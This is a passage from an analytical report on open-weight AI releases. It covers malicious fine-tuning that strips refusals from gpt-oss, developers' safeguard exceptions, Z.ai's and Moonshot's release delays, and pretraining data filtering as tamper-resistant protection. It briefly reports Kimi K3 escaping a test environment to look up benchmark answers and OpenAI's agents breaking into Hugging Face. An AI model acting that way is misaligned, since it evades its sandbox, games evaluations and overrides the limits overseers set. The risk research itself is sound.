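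The results can go out of date quickly, though. The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3's browser exploits are a good reason to recheck both assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits.

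### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made this argument in unusual detail when it released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Earlier open-weight developers had often estimated the danger by reporting how many harmful requests their models refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that a determined attacker would retrain the model, so the released version's behaviour was a poor guide to the danger. They retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

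They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

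Removing refusals had the clearest effect on written questions about biological threats. The released model refused every question and scored 0%, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. Testing only the released model would have shown none of this ability.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology they also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The hacking result in the table comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used a slightly later version of the model.

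| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |
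| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points lower | Not compared |

The models were still weak at practical laboratory problems. None matched the median expert's score of 42% on errors in published protocols. On the unpublished procedures, none reached 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

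Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and most failures came from general faults such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. No model completed any of five simulated attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a program's code for flaws offline, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

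OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field even after retraining. The company also concluded that the release might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology, but would not significantly advance the open frontier.

That was a reasonable conclusion for biology. The comparison may even have overstated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open-weight models, which might also have improved. But gpt-oss was clearly ahead on the questions about unpublished procedures, which were the hardest to prepare for from public material. In hacking, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so it doesn't show whether gpt-oss surpassed existing open-weight models.

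OpenAI was also judging its own product. It asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, and they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

### Who already has a substitute

Test scores don't show whether a particular misuser can use the existing models. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. Someone with one suitable machine could therefore gain a lot from gpt-oss, even though people with more hardware already had models about as capable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they did not count ease of use.

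Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a formula. The capability that a release adds for a group, compared with holding the model back, is

added capability = usefulness × e^(−rate × time)

Here the rate is how quickly the group finds a substitute by other means, such as theft, distillation or another developer's model. The exponential term is the probability that the group still has no substitute at the chosen time. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have found a substitute without the release. On average, the release therefore adds 39% of the model's full usefulness for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. It adds nearly 100% for opportunists, who make little effort to find substitutes.

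The rates are assumed, but they illustrate why a single figure for marginal risk can mislead. A developer that considers only well-resourced attackers may conclude that its release changes little, when its main effect is to give the capability to people who would not otherwise have it. The same calculation can favour release, since defenders may also lack substitutes for the model.

Comparing an open model with closed ones raises a similar problem, because a closed model is a substitute only to the extent that misusers can get past its safeguards. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a misuser might get by jailbreaking the public version or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. If o3's safeguards worked well, the public version would have given misusers less help than the tested one.

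### How later releases made the case

Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework reserved the highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. A model that only matched existing tools would not reach that level, no matter how dangerous those tools were.

Reflection AI defended releasing Beam with much the same argument OpenAI had used for gpt-oss. But Beam's top score on the pathogen test shows that a model can add little overall to what is already available and still be the best open-weight model at one sensitive task.

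GLM-5.3's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. On ExploitBench, it was much better at browser exploits than earlier open-weight models but remained far behind Mythos 5. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Tse and colleagues, published three months after the release, recommends comparing new models with both existing tools and closed models, and testing them more the closer they come to the closed frontier. Z.ai still cited the risk of misuse as its reason for giving security partners access first.

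Developers also have reasons for open release unrelated to misuse. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes a commercial reason for releasing Kimi K3 openly. Three days after launching the model, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing power. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own computers and spread it further than Moonshot could.

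Amazon (2026) said it published Ergo's weights on 1 December to give customers control, letting them run the model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Amazon's figures could also support a marginal-risk argument, because Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks Amazon reported. But Ergo led on all three of Amazon's private tests, including very long tasks, where it scored 20.5 to Kimi's 13.1. These tests cover coding and office work rather than misuse, but whether Ergo advanced the open frontier still depends on which results are used.

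### The moving baseline

The models available for comparison can change while a developer is still testing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss was generally better at biology. When Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Their release reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself was no less dangerous than before.

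OpenAI was right to update the comparison, because someone planning misuse could now download those models. This becomes a problem when every developer does the same. Suppose the best open-weight model can complete 100 tasks on a long test of hacking ability. Five developers then publish models in turn, each completing 5% more tasks than the best one available at the time.

| Release | Tasks completed | Increase over the best open-weight model at the time | Increase over the starting point |
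|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | | |
| First | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| Third | 116 | 5% | 16% |
| Fourth | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| Fifth | 128 | 5% | 28% |

If five releases in a row each improve on the last by 5%, open-weight models end up completing 28% more tasks than at the start. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, and none has to justify the full increase. Imprecise tests make the increase easier to miss. Some scores in the gpt-oss study had margins of error of several percentage points, so a 5% improvement might not have shown up.

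Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open-weight models to the High level without any single large step.

The steps have sometimes been large. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose from 24% to 32% and then to 54% between June and August 2026. A comparison with the previous best open-weight model would have shown GLM-5.3 to be a major advance. The moving baseline is therefore most misleading when progress is gradual, or when developers compare their models with frontier closed models that are improving just as fast.

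### What a single developer can change

Developers can reply that they control only their own releases, so the fourth developer in the example cannot undo the first three. If Kimi K2 is already on the internet, withholding an equally capable model does little to prevent misuse and deprives everyone else of the model's benefits.

This is a good defence of a release that only matches existing models, but a weaker one for a release that exceeds them. If other open-weight developers would take two months to reach the same level, the release gives misusers the capability two months early. Five such releases could bring forward a dangerous level of ability by much more than two months, particularly if each developer builds on the weights and methods the others have published. Many releases also come from the same few companies. Z.ai published both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 that summer, so its own earlier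 model was part of the baseline for the later one.

The reply can also be true for every developer and still lead to a bad result. If five companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can correctly say that holding back alone would achieve nothing, because the other four models would still come out. But if all five held back, misusers would not get the capability. Marginal risk is a poor guide here because the outcome depends on what the companies do together.

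### Fixed thresholds and running totals

A fixed threshold limits capability regardless of what others have released. With a limit of 120 tasks, the fourth release in the example would exceed the threshold even though it was only 5% better than the third. Amazon's safety framework uses such limits, called Critical Capability Thresholds. Amazon tests a model's maximum capability and then assesses its safeguards separately. For an open-weight model, the capability result matters much more because users can remove most of the safeguards.

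Some thresholds that look fixed can still move. OpenAI's High level in biology requires a model to give novices meaningful "counterfactual" help, which is help they would not otherwise have. If the comparison includes the latest open-weight models, a new model that only matches them gives no such help, even if all of them are dangerous. OpenAI's April 2025 framework avoids this by comparing biological help with the tools available in 2021, so later releases don't raise the baseline.

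It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still apply safeguards to that model and tighten them later. An open-weight developer with the same doubt has to decide before publishing, so it needs a wider margin for error. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

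Under their framework, developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses a fixed "red line" for a particular danger. Models below the red lines need the most intensive testing if they exceed the best closed models, standard tests if they match them, and only light checks if they are well below them. As closed models improve, an open-weight model can move from standard tests to light checks without becoming any safer, so the red lines have to stop anything the light checks would miss.

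The other remedy is to track the combined effect of successive releases. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether this effect should change the threshold for the next release. Developers could do this simply by comparing each model with the best open-weight model of a year earlier as well as with the current best. In the example, the fifth developer would then have to report a 28% increase over the year-earlier model as well as the 5% increase over the current best.

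A running total shows the problem but doesn't determine who should stop. The fifth developer could fairly object that the other four had caused most of the increase. Someone would have to set a limit for all of them, which a company can't do for its competitors. Fixed thresholds are more practical because a developer can apply one alone. But they become harder to keep once a rival has published a model that exceeds them, because a developer that withholds an equally capable model then loses customers and protects few people.

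### The same argument in closed developers' safety rules

Developers of closed models have used similar reasoning to keep the option of weakening their safeguards. Most leading companies have published safety frameworks that set out which protections they will add when a model reaches a given level of danger. Some of these frameworks allow exceptions based on what competitors do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company reduce its required safeguards if another developer released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

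Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its model would add little risk. The company would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate it.

These exceptions make some sense, because filters also block honest users, which is hard to justify if every misuser has an equally good substitute. But Commey's distinction between groups applies here too. A professional team may do just as well with a freely downloaded model while an opportunist still depends on the closed one. Weakening the filters would then help the opportunist.

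Open and closed developers can also cite each other's models to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose a closed developer releases a dangerous model behind effective filters. An open-weight developer then releases an equally capable model, arguing that the capability already exists, and the closed developer relaxes its filters because misusers can download the open-weight model. The open-weight developer's argument is mistaken because the filters had kept the capability from misusers.

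OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would do little to limit this. If the competitor's model is open-weight and its users can remove the refusals, almost any filter on a closed model is more protective. The requirement not to increase the overall risk matters more, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a change met it.

Closed developers do not always relax safeguards when other models offer the same capability. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked a technique even though weaker models could produce the same exploit. But Anthropic added the classifier under government pressure, so this is weak evidence of what a developer would choose to do on its own.

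## Whether open-weight developers will hold back dangerous models

Open-weight developers have held back very little so far. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by 11 days in August 2026, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model in November. Both companies cited misuse as their reason, but anyone could download either model within two weeks of its launch.

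### Z.ai's decision on GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that selected partners would get the model first. Only verified users would get its most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

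Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the weights' release to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times, and volunteers had posted compressed versions that need less hardware.

Z.ai did not say who would make the final decision or what test result would have stopped the release. It also set the release date before the assessments were complete, which suggests it had already decided to publish. Partners can still use a fixed delay to find and fix flaws, but a developer that might withhold a model would have to leave open whether it will publish.

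*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of a smaller model from the same family, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the larger model's weights were still pending. Z.ai's model card gives hacking scores only for the larger model, so it is unclear how much of its hacking skill Flash shares. If Flash shares much of it, delaying the larger model's weights protected less than it seemed to.

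The licence does little to prevent misuse. Flash has the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The larger model's licence is nearly identical but adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $10 billion, including affiliates, must first pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides what the review covers. Large hosting companies serve many customers, so a review could do some good. But the condition exempts smaller hosts and anyone who runs the model privately. It looks more like commercial protection than a safeguard, because it applies to the companies best placed to take Z.ai's hosting business.

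Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights with more sophistication. Critics replied that the safeguards would be harder to enforce once people could download the model, alter it or combine it with other tools. The public justification was a real change, since Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but the critics are right that the delay did little to keep the capability from misusers.

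### Moonshot's two releases

Moonshot also sells access to its models before it publishes their weights. Kimi K3 launched on 16 July, according to the UK and US institutes' joint assessment, and its weights followed on 27 July, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available immediately through its apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode confirmed their release in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

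| Model | Launch | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 12 days |

Z.ai's safety delay was thus no longer than the gap Moonshot leaves anyway between launching a model and releasing its weights. Such a gap is commercially valuable because only the developer can sell access to the model until the weights are out. Z.ai was already offering GLM-5.3 through subscriptions of $18 to $168 a month before it released the weights. Its safety reason may still have been true, and it may well have used the time for testing, but the length of the delay isn't evidence of extra caution.

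Moonshot's main precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro was to change the training. According to the company's account, which Maier (2026) summarises in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's hacking ability had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training. The company traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

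Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts to write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with access to the source code and a short hint. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81.0%. Constantin (2026) adds in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the original Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. These are the company's own figures from its own test, but a developer trying to look safe would be unlikely to invent such a small reduction.

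The cuts did not obviously hurt Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. A developer gives up little by removing a dangerous skill if it can keep the useful ones, but restraint is much harder to expect when customers, such as security teams, are paying for the dangerous skill itself.

Moonshot also said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), that it aims not to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability. It added that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer made it a rule to stay behind closed models of that age, the lag in hacking could not fall below three months. But the rule would allow more dangerous models as closed models improved,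 so it would delay the open release of a capability without ever preventing it.

Other pressures may have influenced Moonshot. In July, the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. China also proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the launch, but that was too late to have prompted the changes in training unless Moonshot knew about the proposal in advance.

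Meta's motive is less clear. The company had published the weights of its Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark closed at launch and only later promised to release weights. A closed launch can reflect caution, but it also keeps rivals from hosting the model. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart unless the developer publishes the test results behind its decision.

### What a developer gains by publishing

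Developers give up some revenue when they publish weights, because other companies can then sell access to the same model. They can limit this loss through the licence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot put commercial obligations on companies that host the model as a service and earn above a certain amount. A developer also loses less hosting revenue by publishing if it lacks the computers to serve its customers, as Moonshot did in July.

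Releasing a model's weights can bring a developer users it might never have won otherwise. Forkast, a news site, reports that analysts think Chinese companies use free weights to undercut American prices, then compete on distribution and tools for AI agents. Many large American companies worry about sending data to a Chinese provider, and with downloadable weights they don't have to. A developer that withholds its best model gives up part of this advantage, and it loses the most when a rival publishes instead.

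Concern for its reputation could lead a developer either to release a model or to hold it back. Z.ai gained attention when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, after safeguards had prevented American models from helping. A serious attack using GLM-5.3 could damage Z.ai's reputation. However, a developer has no record of what an attacker does with a downloaded model, so the public may never learn which model was used.

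The same problem weakens legal liability as an incentive to withhold a model. Suppose a release would bring a developer $50 million in business and cause $200 million in expected damage to other people. A developer that expected to pay for 5% of the damage would lose $10 million and still gain $40 million overall. Withholding the model would be the better choice only if the developer expected to pay for more than a quarter of the damage. Victims would struggle to prove a claim that large when they can't show which model the attacker ran.

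Chinese national strategy has so far favoured publishing model weights, though less clearly than before. The Next Web notes that Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI. According to Forkast, Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss barring foreigners from frontier models. Such a ban would make developers withhold weights from foreigners to serve national interests, whatever the developers thought about misuse.

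### The least cautious developer sets the date

Even a developer that cares about misuse has little reason to wait if another developer will publish a similar model. Suppose four developers can each train a model with the same new hacking skill. They finish at different times and plan to hold back the weights for different periods.

| Developer | Model ready | Planned wait | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
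| A | January | 6 months | July |
| B | February | 1 month | March |
| C | April | None | April |
| D | June | 3 months | September |

Misusers get the skill in March, when B publishes. In general, they get it on the earliest date given by adding "ready" and "wait" for each developer. A's wait delays misuse by two months, from January to March, and its remaining four months add no further delay. If B also waited six months, C would still publish in April, so misuse would be delayed by only one more month. If all four developers waited six months, misusers would get the skill in July.

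Competition makes this worse. Once A expects B to publish in March, A would lose customers by waiting past March and would protect nobody. If most customers go to whoever publishes first, A would rather publish in February, which gives B a reason to skip its month of testing. This can continue until every developer publishes as soon as its model is ready, even if all four would have preferred that everyone wait.

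On Moonshot's own exploit test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, between the cut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released and the uncut version it held back. Releasing the uncut version would have raised the best open-weight score in that comparison by about five points. The cuts lowered Kimi's own score by 9.5 points, but they withheld much less than that from anyone who could download DeepSeek's model instead.

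Unlike in the example, models aren't fully interchangeable and developers can influence each other. A developer far ahead of its open-weight rivals can substantially delay misuse on its own. If nobody else could match A until October, A's six-month wait would delay misuse by the full six months. Developers also watch one another. Moonshot published its comparison two months after Z.ai had justified a delay on safety grounds. If customers or governments come to expect such steps, the least cautious developer may become more careful too.

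Few developers are also at the open frontier, and the leading ones are Chinese, so one government could impose the same limits on all of them, which no company can do to its rivals. Such limits would have a noticeable but limited effect on the general ability of open-weight models. Without Chinese releases, Amazon's Ergo would have been the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, and the lag behind closed models would have been about six months instead of three.

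### Brockman's warning and the reply

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the model's launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and some of its objections to open weights are not about safety. Krywko reports that Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, argued after Kimi K3's launch that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Brockman's warning came weeks after OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face.

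Brockman's prediction could still be right. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 did poorly at exploits in the American and British tests. But GLM-5.3 is much better at exploits, so Kimi K3's results are weak evidence about the model Brockman warned about.

Z.ai answered that restricted access gives a few closed-model companies control over who can defend themselves. It wanted small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software to have the same tools. It also launched an "Open Source Shield" programme to check selected projects for flaws. By its own count, its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it considered critical or high-severity. Moonshot made a similar argument about old software that few people inspect.

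The objection to restricted access is serious, because Hugging Face had a legitimate need and the American models refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

But much of Z.ai's argument supports giving more defenders access, which doesn't require publishing weights. Z.ai could have admitted thousands of small teams to its trusted-access programme and kept the model on its servers. Publishing weights also ensures that nobody can refuse defenders access or cut them off, but it does the same for attackers.

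### Rules on publishing weights

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed frontier models. The Next Web reported that the framework left out open-weight models in mid-2026. Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. The toughest American action so far, the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, was against a closed model.

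The EU's AI Act does not forbid developers to publish weights, but it could make some of them justify a release. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must assess and reduce serious risks whether the weights are open or closed. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations. It exempts other free and open-source models from some paperwork.

China's proposed export controls could affect publication most directly, because the leading open-weight developers are based there. The draft, released on 16 October 2026, covers 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft also requires companies to register specified exports in advance until the list is final.

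The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If officials count publishing weights for foreigners to download as deployment, a Chinese company could sell the use of a model's hacking skills abroad from its own servers but could not publish the weights. That would reverse the present incentive to publish. It would also keep filters and monitoring in place, although this does not appear to be the draft's main purpose. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft.

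### What real withholding would look like

The clearest evidence that open-weight developers will hold back dangerous models would be a finished model whose weights stayed private because it failed a test its developer had announced beforehand. The developer would have to name the test, the failing score and the person or body that decides whether to release the weights. It would also have to keep the weights private beyond the usual 11 or 12 days, while rivals were winning customers with their own releases. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot has done this.

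A company that withholds a model's weights but still sells access to it could be protecting its profits. Safety would be a more convincing explanation if the company also limited the dangerous functions on its paid service, or published the weights of an equally profitable model that passed the test. To check how much ability a developer had removed from a model, outside testers would need both the original and reduced versions.

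If several developers were holding back hacking skills in particular, the measured lag behind closed models would eventually grow in hacking but not in ordinary programming. GLM-5.3 instead improved fastest at writing exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because Moonshot tried to separate the two skills. An outside comparison with closed models would show whether it has fallen behind only in hacking.

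## Whether safeguards can be built into downloadable weights

If an open-weight model never learned the dangerous skills, it could match a closed model in general ability without ending the protection that the closed model's safeguards provide. Experiments on small models suggest that this could work for biology, where developers can leave the relevant texts out of the training data. The approach is less promising for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Nobody has yet shown that it works in a model near the frontier.

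### Why refusals are shallow

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of its training. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes refusal training as a "wrapper" around the model's abilities. A little further training can undo the refusals because it only has to change the model's behavior, without teaching it any biology.

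Removing refusals also increases usable dangerous ability more in larger models, presumably because they know more. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) showed this by comparing models of different sizes with and without their refusals.

Some researchers have tried to train particular knowledge out of a finished model, which they call unlearning. Developers of unlearning methods often report that the effect withstands thousands of steps of further training (each step adjusts the weights once, based on a small batch of examples). When other researchers tested the methods, the best held for only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to make such claims easier to check by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds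 of tampering.

### Never teaching the dangerous material

The alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the data before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from research papers on sensitive biology. It flagged about 8% of the documents. A strict version discarded all of them, including many harmless ones. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

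The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about subjects close to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models knew much less about these subjects than the unfiltered one, and did about as well on unrelated tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The safeguard withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid those later safeguards.

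In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, the MIT researcher who co-led the study, also puts the improvement at about tenfold. He calls the work a proof of concept and says that methods applied after pretraining still fail after a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at best.

### Stronger versions in 2026

Two studies in 2026 improved on this approach, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. This removes medical passages from documents about other subjects and keeps the rest of each document. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

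When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, the model trained without medical words refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and still answered ordinary questions. This is evidence against the worry that a filtered model might not recognise a dangerous request.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the documents removed by filtering as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone.

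| Study | Largest model | Further training the safeguard withstood | Ordinary ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filtering | 6.9 billion parameters | Over 10 times as much as safeguards added after pretraining | None found in unrelated subjects |
| Rathi and Radford, word-level filtering | 1.8 billion | 13 times as much as unlearning | Slight loss in biology |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering plus negative examples | 1.0 billion | 20 times as much as document filtering | Little in general, more in biology |

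The absolute amounts of training cannot be compared between studies because O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. The ratios are also uncertain. Rathi and Radford's results imply that word-level filtering withstands nearly nine times as much further training as document filtering, but Glarou and Jaggi found only about a twofold advantage on a somewhat smaller model.

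In both 2026 studies, the methods worked better in larger models. The advantage of Glarou and Jaggi's method over document filtering rose from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in their largest. If that trend continued, the methods would work better still in frontier models, but Kimi K3 is roughly 400 times larger than even the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Casper and colleagues report that one form of data filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, a large model. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, but developers rarely disclose how much data they removed. As of March 2026, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against harmful retraining before release.

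### What a tenfold improvement is worth

Even the strongest of these safeguards takes little computing power to overcome. The 2.09 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment are about as much text as 20 books, and only 0.01% of the text the model had been trained on. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Casper and colleagues think that thousands of training steps might cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

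The harder part may be finding the right text. Researchers use harmless biology, chemistry and hacking datasets and tests as stand-ins, and these cost over $200,000 to make. A collection of dangerous material might be harder to assemble, because experts would have to select and check it. Nobody has measured how good the collection would have to be. If experts are needed, filtering would mainly stop novices, whom developers of closed models most fear helping with biological weapons.

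One capable team could still restore the knowledge and publish the restored model. But that team would need biological expertise and a willingness to spread the material, while a hobbyist who strips out refusals needs neither. Restored models would therefore probably be much rarer than models without refusals.

### Handing the model what it lacks

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Some methods applied after pretraining made models worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences held up when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and trained the models further. Casper and colleagues consider this problem unsolved.

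Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data protects less as models become able to search the web for it themselves. However, people who can find the right paper already have much of what they need, so the model may add little. A model that knows nothing about a subject may also search badly, as human novices do, though Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering is therefore most useful when the knowledge is scattered or hard to find, and least useful when a single paper describes the whole procedure.

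### Why biology suits filtering better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Filtering has worked poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data. Much dangerous biology is precise knowledge of this sort, and most users would hardly miss it. Some developers of specialised biological models already leave viral data out of training, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes.

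Hacking skills are harder to separate from those needed for defense and ordinary programming. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, divides work on a known flaw into three stages: explaining the flaw, writing an input that shows it is real, and writing an exploit. Defenders need at least the first two stages, and someone who has completed them has done much of the work for the third. All three require an understanding of how programs work and fail, which a model also needs to fix ordinary bugs.

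Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best practical example of trying to build safeguards into downloadable weights. Moonshot removed security material from the model's training, but in the company's own test the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement in writing exploits. Others can also add hacking skill after release, as *Feyospace-v1* (2026) did by further training existing open-weight models on programming and security tasks.

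### Removable modules

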